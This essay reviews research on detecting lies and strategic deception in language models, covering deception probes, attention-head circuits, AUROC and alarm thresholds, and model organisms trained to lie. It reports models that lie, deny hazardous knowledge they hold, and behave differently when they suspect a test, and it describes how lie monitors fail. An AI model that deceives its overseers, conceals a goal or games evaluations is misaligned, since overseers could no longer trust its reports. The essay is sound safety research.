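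A model that lies on instruction may simply be following the instruction, and a model in role-play may not be lying at all. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite, and note that some role-play prompts may cause a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Strategic deceit also requires the model to predict what someone else will think.

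### From computations to intentions

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that we don't yet know what such a detector should look for. Calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and goals, which the essay calls an intentional description, while a circuit is an algorithmic description. Nobody has worked out how the two kinds of description relate in general.

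In the most convenient case, one variable inside the model would correspond to one intentional state. The essay's example is the refusal direction, though the usual direction seems to contain information about harm as well as refusal. Deception might instead consist of several simpler states, each with its own variable. The model might also represent the same thing in several overlapping ways and use different ones depending on how a question is phrased.

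The hardest possibility is that no variable corresponds to deception at all. When a chess program searches through possible moves, the knowledge that one move is better than another lies in the whole search, and we couldn't read it from any single part. The essay compares looking for such a part to the mistake of a visitor in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, who sees all of Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

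The essay proposes breaking strategic deception into capabilities that researchers can study separately, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and hiding one's reasoning. This also helps to rule out cases like a model trained to always say that the sky is green, which is not strategically deceptive because its answer doesn't depend on what it expects anyone to believe.

Even a researcher who only wants a score that goes up when a model lies has to label examples as lies, and those labels depend on what the model believes.

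### Is there a deception circuit?

Most of the evidence on deception comes from probes, which don't show that the model uses the information they detect. A few studies test this by intervening on the model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off attention heads one at a time in two layers of a model and found that only a few of the 64 heads had much effect on lying, averaged over 50 prompts. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched individual heads and found that those with the largest effects on lying were concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

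The most extensive causal evidence comes from Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, who compared three tasks:

- sycophancy, where a user asserts something false and the model may agree
- "factual lying", where the model reads true and false statements
- instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood

For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between the two conditions, such as true and false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for factual lying. When Pandey set the shared heads' output to zero, the rate at which the model agreed with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). The effects of individual edges also correlated above 0.97 between the three tasks.

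This is good evidence for a shared circuit that marks statements as wrong, but calling it a lying circuit is misleading. Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and explicitly excludes intent. In the factual-lying task, the model judges false statements rather than making them. The shared heads also seem to reduce sycophancy, since the model agreed with more falsehoods without them. A monitor that reads their signal might well raise an alarm when an honest model detects a user's mistake.

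The overlap is also weaker for instructed lying, at 6 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 10 of the top 40 in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The high edge correlations leave out edges that only one task uses, and don't show that the effects are equally large. When users pressed an opinion on a question with no right answer, many of the same heads mattered, but the direction these heads wrote was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. So the shared heads carry different signals in the two cases, much as happens when the names swap places in the John-and-Mary task.

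*The Point of No Return* (2026) comes closer to strategic deceit. It finds the sentence in a model's reasoning where the model commits to deceiving, then replaces the outputs of a few heads during that sentence with outputs from an honest continuation. Its controls include random heads and replacements from unrelated deceptive runs, which help to show whether the honest information matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. Even a successful result would be evidence about only one kind of deception. So far, none of these studies provides causal evidence that a single "deception circuit" produces instructed lies, evasions and strategic deceit.

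### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually score deception probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies.

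Suppose a probe gives three lies in ordinary chat the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and three honest answers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. Now suppose that every score is 0.4 higher in coding sessions and 0.4 lower in emails, and that the alarm goes off above 0.6 everywhere:

| Setting | Lies | Honest answers | AUROC | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
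|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Coding | 0.8, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Email | 0.0, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a setting, so it can't reveal a failure of scalar invariance, where the same level of deception gets different scores in different settings. Stretching all the scores in one setting wouldn't change it either. However, an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score moves in the wrong direction, which is a configural failure.

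### Lies in the context and lies in the answer

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 306 true facts, they wrote two versions of a conversation. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. In both, the assistant begins to state the same fact and stops five words before the end. The probes read only these identical words, so any difference they detect must come from the system prompt.

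On facts held out from training, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 and the worst had 0.948. Bajwa and Poesio then tried two new datasets:

| Test data | Examples | What makes an answer deceptive | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 54 | The situation described in the system prompt | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | 742 | The answer itself | 0.706 |
| Both together | 796 | Either | 0.722 |

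In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer, and only the background information differs. Bajwa and Poesio call this context-defined deception, and their training data have the same form. In Roleplaying, deception is content-defined, meaning the character has the same reason to lie in both versions but tells the truth in one and lies in the other.

This explanation is plausible. A probe trained on contrasting system prompts might learn to detect that the model has been told to deceive, or that it has something to hide. That would be enough for AI Liar but useless in Roleplaying, where both answers follow the same prompt. However, the two datasets differ in many ways, and one has only 54 examples.

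A result from a larger model also complicates the explanation. Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using the same design of honest and deceptive prompts, and Bajwa and Poesio cite its AUROC on Roleplaying as 0.964. So a probe trained on context-defined lies can sometimes detect content-defined ones. Bajwa and Poesio think the model's size may explain the difference, but they didn't test a larger model themselves. They also cite a study of probes for high-stakes conversations, in which going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916. If deception probes improve as slowly with size, size can't explain most of the gap.

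Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model along the probes' directions. On the two new datasets, steering could change the model's judgment of whether a transcript was deceptive, but it had little effect on how deceptive the model's own answers were, as rated by a language model.

### Does each kind of lie need its own probe?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and exaggeration. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-IT with each pair. Their earlier tests had suggested that the choice of prompts affects probe performance most. Across 2,000 probes, that choice explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer.

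Natarajan and colleagues then generated a test set for each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat a generic honest-versus-deceptive probe on 12 of them. Matching therefore helps, but for half of the types, at least three other probes did better than the matching one. They acknowledge that many probes did well on some types, which suggests that the probes partly detect a shared signal. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at about 0.85 on average.

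No single direction worked on all of the ten existing datasets either. The generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though this figure is optimistic because the choice came after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers in almost every dataset.

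On one dataset, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know, the generic probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat an answer as deceptive if it doesn't fit the role the model is playing. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

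### Does the model believe the opposite?

All these tests need examples in which the model really is lying. For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Lying is harder to confirm in model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

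Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 of their own, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some of these, for example, reason privately that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They discarded every response in which the written reasoning contained no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained from one Qwen model acted on the gender they had been taught in 60% of such cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%. The belief is relevant to these tasks but not necessary for them, so even a model that fully held it wouldn't score 100%.

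Cooney and colleagues point out that the procedure is partly circular. Showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that somebody could already detect in some setting.

They trained each of these detectors afresh for every model, then compared prompted lies with those of the model organisms:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
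|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no answers to 50 other questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to select those lies.

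The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about gender in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt instead of training the model on it, Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of only 0.68. It therefore detects this kind of lie poorly, whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the prompted version, so the training probably caused its failure.

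### When the wording gives the lie away

A probe can also do well for a reason unrelated to lying. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied evasions in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separated 139 such lies from 2,000 honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936.

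Most of that success requires no access to the model's activations. Of the lies, 125 (89.9%) deny having knowledge, but only 135 of the honest answers (6.75%) do. A rule that simply checks for a denial ranks a lie higher when the lie is a denial and the honest answer isn't, and ties when both are denials or neither is. Its AUROC is therefore

0.899 × 0.9325 + ½ × (0.899 × 0.0675 + 0.101 × 0.9325) ≈ 0.916

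To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only answers that read "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. Random directions in the activation space can do nearly as well on so few examples, and about 2.5% of them score above 0.733. The probe may detect whether the model knows the answer, but the lies and honest answers also respond to different questions, so it could be detecting differences between the questions instead.

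Al Zami and colleagues also built directions by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play. On the identical answers, the three main role-play directions scored 0.712 to 0.721 in Llama, no better than the best random directions. A direction built from deceptive role-play therefore gives little help in recognising this kind of evasion.

They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denials after every question, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. On answers with matched wording, this direction was better than the random directions in Llama and Mistral, barely better in Qwen, and no better in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. This gives some support to breaking deception into parts. But the same direction scored 0.277 on instructed lies in Gemma, so a direction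 that helps with one kind of lie can point the wrong way for another.

### When the alarm threshold stays fixed

A monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC partly because they thought thresholds weren't comparable between their training data and new data. But Cooney and colleagues set a threshold for each detector in their table so that it flagged 1% of a model's answers to the everyday instructions in Alpaca, then used the same threshold on the lies.

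For Apollo's probe, balanced accuracy fell much further than AUROC. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, but the probe reached only 0.52. This gap doesn't prove that the baseline moved, because a strict threshold misses many lies even when the baseline stays the same. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flagged exactly 1% of honest answers in the new setting would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.54.

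The evasions are a clearer case. The probe with an AUROC of 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. It scored most of the lies higher than most of the honest answers in the same dataset, but every lie fell below the threshold, as in the email row of the invented example. The crude rule of flagging every denial would have caught 125 of the lies, with 135 false alarms.

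Even how the threshold is set can change the result. Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by its average score across tokens. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

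Setting a new threshold for each kind of lie does not fully solve the problem. When Al Zami and colleagues did so, balanced accuracy changed by at most a few hundredths. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the best of their six detectors caught 47% of Llama's lies on average. AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers across all thresholds, but a monitor that must raise few false alarms depends on the highest-scoring answers.

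None of these studies tests separately for changes in the intercepts and the slopes. Researchers could start by comparing the average scores of honest answers. If a probe measures the intention to deceive, honest answers should score about the same in chat, coding and role-play, since the intention is absent. A difference would suggest that the probe also responds to the setting, although the model might instead be considering lying more often in some settings before it decides to tell the truth.

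### Lies that nobody can sample

Researchers have no labelled sample of the lies that matter most for safety, which are those a highly capable model might tell in real use to conceal a goal of its own. Cooney and colleagues taught their model organisms to imitate a model that had followed a prompt, so the resulting lies may resemble prompted lies more than they resemble lies that arise in ordinary training. The team also didn't train any model to evade the detectors.

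A test may fail to produce a representative sample even if its prompts look exactly like real ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of the company's automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect its behavior. If a model lies less, or lies differently, when it suspects a test, collecting more test transcripts won't correct the bias.

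Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors are far from being able to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". They find it more plausible that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if the detectors sometimes respond to misbehaviour in general.

A company that uses such a detector can at least control how often it flags conversations. It can score a sample of real conversations and adjust the threshold until the detector flags 1% of them. But a detector that catches most lies and one that catches none can both flag 1% of conversations. To tell them apart, the company would need examples of the lies it is trying to find.
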